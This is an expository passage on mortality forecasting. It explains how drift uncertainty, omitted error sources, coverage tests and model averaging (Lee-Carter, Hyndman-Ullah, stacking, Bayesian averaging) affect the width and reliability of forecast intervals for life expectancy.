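Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a share h/(n + h) of the total forecast variance, where h is the forecast horizon in years and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. For example, if the yearly shocks to life expectancy have a standard deviation of 0.2 years and the forecaster has 40 past changes, that share is h/(40 + h).

| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from uncertain drift | Share from drift | 95% interval (years) | 95% interval if the drift were known (years) |
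|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% | ±1.4 | ±1.2 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 33% | ±2.1 | ±1.8 |
| 40 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 50% | ±3.5 | ±2.5 |
| 80 | 3.20 | 6.40 | 67% | ±6.1 | ±3.5 |

Yearly shocks cause most of the forecast uncertainty at first. Error in the estimated trend grows faster, contributing as much as the shocks when the horizon is as long as the data series and more after that. Ignoring this error hardly matters at ten years, but at 80 years it makes the forecast interval little more than half as wide as it should be.

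Shang, Booth and Hyndman (2011), in *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy*, report that Lee and Carter left uncertainty in the estimated drift out of their intervals. Lee and Carter acknowledged that including it would raise the standard error by 25 percent after 50 years. The formula for a random walk with drift gives the same figure for their 1900–1989 data, which contain 89 yearly changes: √(1 + 50/89) = 1.25.

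A longer data series gives a more precise estimate of the drift, which supports the rule of thumb that the data should cover two to three times the forecast horizon. At those lengths, uncertainty in the drift accounts for between a quarter and a third of the forecast variance. For Denmark, starting the data in 1990 instead of 1960 leaves 26 yearly changes instead of 56. If the yearly shocks are the same size, the later start widens a 50-year interval by about a quarter. It also shifts the central forecast by up to several years, and the variance formula does not include this shift.

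### What the formula leaves out

In a Lee-Carter model, the forecaster multiplies the uncertainty in the time index by b(x) to get an interval for the log death rate at each age. If b(x) is 0.09 at one age and 0.01 at another, the index contributes a ninth as much uncertainty at the second age. The intervals are therefore narrowest at the ages where mortality has improved least. The calculation treats b(x) as known and constant over time, although improvement has been shifting towards older ages.

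The formula also treats the starting level as exact, but Lee and Miller's jump-off error of 0.6 years was three times the standard error of a one-year forecast in the example above.

The formula allows for error in estimating a fixed drift but not for changes in the drift, which is probably its most serious omission over long horizons. Suppose life expectancy has been rising by 0.25 years a year, the pace of the record line, and the rise then slows to the UN's long-run pace of 0.125. After 40 years, life expectancy is 5 years below the central forecast, well outside the ±3.5 years in the table. The slowdown after 2010 showed that the pace can change.

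Shocks may also carry over from year to year. If half of each shock recurs the next year, a quarter the year after, and so on, its total effect is eventually twice its initial size. Long-range intervals should then be almost twice as wide as they would be without this carryover.

Finally, an interval calculated from one model does not include the disagreement between models. The five forecasts for Portuguese women in 2040 were up to 6.1 years apart.

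### How wide the intervals are

Keilman and Pham used life expectancies from 1960–2000 to calculate 95 percent forecast intervals for 18 European countries. Their time-series models were more elaborate than a random walk, but the intervals widened at about the same rate. They were 3 years wide on average for forecasts ten years ahead and typically 9 years wide for forecasts 50 years ahead. The random-walk formula gives the same threefold increase when the drift is estimated from 40 past changes.

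Interval widths vary greatly between populations. Stoeldraijer and colleagues report that Keilman and Pham's interval for the Netherlands in 2050 spanned 13.1 years for women and 7.7 for men, and that Statistics Netherlands considers ten years a good indicator of the uncertainty. The six rate-based methods that Stoeldraijer and colleagues ran differed by only about two years. They conclude that all the Dutch projections they reviewed are acceptable given this uncertainty, but this is a weak test because almost any serious forecast would fall within a 13-year interval.

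Even so, the intervals may be too narrow. At ten years ahead, a 95 percent interval 3 years wide corresponds to an 80 percent interval of about ±1.0 year. For women in the official forecasts studied, the matching figure was 1.9 years. Those errors arose mainly because the forecasts assumed too little progress, a source of error that calculations based on yearly shocks do not include.

In an annuity, the uncertainty is smaller in proportion to the price. Shang and Haberman priced Australian annuities using their forecasts of life-table deaths and an interest rate of 4.1 percent. For a 60-year-old woman, an annuity that pays $1 a year for up to 15 years costs $10.59, and the width of the 95 percent interval is 2 percent of the price. If the payments can last up to 30 years, the price is $15.29 and the width is 6 percent of the price. The last payments are the most uncertain, but at that interest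 rate a dollar due in 30 years is worth only 29 cents today.

### How often outcomes fall inside

Researchers can test forecast intervals by counting how many withheld outcomes fall inside them. Shang, Booth and Hyndman did this for ten Lee-Carter-type methods, using data on men and women in 14 countries. They forecast each year from 1975 to 2004 one year ahead, with 80 percent intervals. The table shows the average percentage of outcomes that fell inside the intervals for six of the methods.

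| Method | Death rates, men | Death rates, women | Life expectancy, men | Life expectancy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lee-Carter | 24 | 16 | 55 | 49 |
| Lee and Miller | 22 | 26 | 32 | 53 |
| Booth, Maindonald and Smith | 16 | 22 | 29 | 50 |
| Hyndman and Ullah | 56 | 55 | 78 | 92 |
| Hyndman and Ullah, data from 1950 | 34 | 36 | 45 | 74 |
| Hyndman and Ullah, recent years weighted | 69 | 68 | 99 | 98 |

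For death rates, all six methods fell short of 80 percent, and the three simpler ones reached about a quarter at best. Uncertainty in the drift cannot explain the shortfall, because it accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance one year ahead when the drift is estimated from 40 past changes. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference between methods to the number of error sources each includes. The Lee-Carter methods include two: the forecast of the time index and the part of the death rates that the model does not explain. Hyndman and Ullah's methods add smoothing error and the random variation in observed rates.

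For life expectancy, the coverage of the prediction intervals varies widely between countries. Hyndman and Ullah's intervals for men contained 78 percent of outcomes on average, very close to the intended share, but they contained all 30 outcomes in England, France, Iceland and Sweden and only three of the 30 in Scotland. With 30 outcomes per population, chance would typically move the percentage by about 7 points, far too little to explain the Scottish result.

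The weighted version's intervals, by contrast, were too wide. In 21 of the 28 populations, they contained all 30 life expectancies. An insurer that relied on them would set aside more money than it needed.

Leaving out the data before 1950 lowered the percentage of observed values that fell inside the prediction intervals of Hyndman and Ullah's method in every column of the table. The older data include wars and epidemics, which make yearly shocks look large. Including these data probably widened the intervals enough to offset, by accident, errors that the method leaves out.

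### Setting the width from past errors

Forecasters can also base the width of an interval on a method's past errors. Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths*, did this with Japanese life-table deaths for 1975–2022, divided into three 16-year periods. Starting from the first period, they forecast the second and calculated the standard deviation of the errors at each age. They then found the multiple of the standard deviation that would contain 80 or 95 percent of those errors and used it for forecasts of the third period.

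If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, an 80 percent interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the forecast. In one model for women, this multiple was 1.41 one year ahead, 3.87 ten years ahead and 5.46 twelve years ahead. Multiples this large suggest that the errors at long horizons mostly had the same sign. For example, errors of 9, 10 and 11 have a standard deviation of only 1, but an interval centred on the forecast has to extend 11 units either side to contain them all. A method based only on the spread of errors would miss this bias.

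Shang and Haberman applied the procedure to both sexes with three models and two transformations. In the versions with six components, the 95 percent intervals contained 86 to 96 percent of the outcomes. Intervals from conformal prediction, which sets the width directly from the ranked sizes of past errors, contained only 74 to 89 percent. Conformal prediction needs large samples and assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and neither condition holds well for 16 years of a changing trend.

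Shang and Haberman's 24-country study used the multiple-based procedure for forecasts 1 to 19 years ahead. Averaged over these horizons, the coverage of the 80 percent intervals differed from 80 percent by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on sex, transformation and number of components. These figures are for deaths at each age, not life expectancy, and they do not show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide.

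The deaths-based intervals came closer to their targets than the Lee-Carter intervals, but the improvement seems to come mainly from setting the width from past errors, which only the deaths-based studies did. The studies also used different years, horizons and quantities, so the comparison is not good evidence for modelling deaths. When Shang and Haberman applied their procedure to Australian death rates, it improved the coverage of Hyndman and Ullah's rate-based model, whose standard 80 percent intervals had contained 57 percent of men's smoothed death rates one year ahead and only 37 percent ten years ahead. Such tests reach about 20 years ahead, so they cannot confirm the width of a 50-year interval.

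### Combining models

Averaging several models avoids relying on a single one. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight depends on how probable the observed data are under that model. The combined variance then includes the disagreement between the models:

combined variance = weighted average of the models' variances + weighted average of (model forecast − combined forecast)²

Suppose two models with equal weight forecast 86 and 90 years, each with a standard error of 1.5. The combined forecast is 88, and its variance is 2.25 + 4 = 6.25. The standard error rises to 2.5, and the 95 percent interval widens from ±2.9 to ±4.9 years.

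Stacking instead has each model forecast withheld years, then uses a regression to find the weights that bring the combined forecasts closest to the outcomes. The weights can differ by horizon, so a model whose forecasts start out accurate but drift from the outcomes can get more weight in the first few years than later.

Nguyen (2026), in *Design a Reliable LLM-Integrated Interface for Mortality Forecasting*, reran a published comparison through a plain-language interface to existing forecasting software. The comparison tested six models, including Lee-Carter and Cairns-Blake-Dowd, on men aged 50 to 89 in England and Wales. Stacking and other combinations had smaller errors than the single models at nearly all horizons up to 15 years. Nguyen also notes that Bayesian averaging tends to do worse at long horizons. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because it covers only one sex in one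 population and horizons of up to 15 years.

In 2017, Vasilis Kontis and colleagues combined 21 models to forecast life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries in 2030, weighting the models by how well they had predicted withheld years. They gave South Korean women a 90 percent chance of exceeding 86.7 years, the highest national figure in 2012, and a 57 percent chance of exceeding 90. South Korea's statistical office estimated women's life expectancy at 86.6 years in 2024. Exceeding 86.7 by 2030 should therefore be easy, but exceeding 90 would require an average gain of almost 0.6 years annually, more than twice the rate at which the highest national life expectancy has risen.

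An average of 21 models gave central forecasts for US life expectancy in 2030 of 83.3 years for women and 79.5 for men, or about 81.4 for both sexes together. US life expectancy was 79.0 in 2024, so it would have to rise by 0.4 years annually to reach 81.4 by 2030. Both forecasts now look too high. The models had little data from the slowdown after 2010, and averaging them could not make up for that.

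### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. If each of M models has an error variance of v, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, then

variance of the average's error = v × [r + (1 − r)/M]

Averaging 21 models with uncorrelated errors cuts the typical error to about a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has about nine-tenths of a single model's error, and adding more models brings almost no further gain.

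Mortality models are likely to have highly correlated errors because they are fitted to the same data and often extend it in the same way. Most Lee-Carter variants, for example, extrapolate the time index linearly. Shang and colleagues found that none of their ten methods captured how quickly mortality was falling at older ages, so an average of the ten would have had the same fault.

Suppose three models forecast life expectancies of 84, 85 and 86 years because all of them continue the past trend, but the trend then weakens and the outcome is 82. The average forecast is 3 years too high, while the lowest is 2 years too high. The disagreement between the models adds only 0.67 to the combined variance, compared with a squared error of 9 for the average, so their close agreement would have made the forecast look more certain than it was.

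Weights based on past accuracy do not solve this problem, because they favour the models that best predicted the withheld years. To allow for a slowdown, the forecaster has to include a model in which the trend can change, and decide how likely such a change is. Past data contain few examples from which to estimate that probability.
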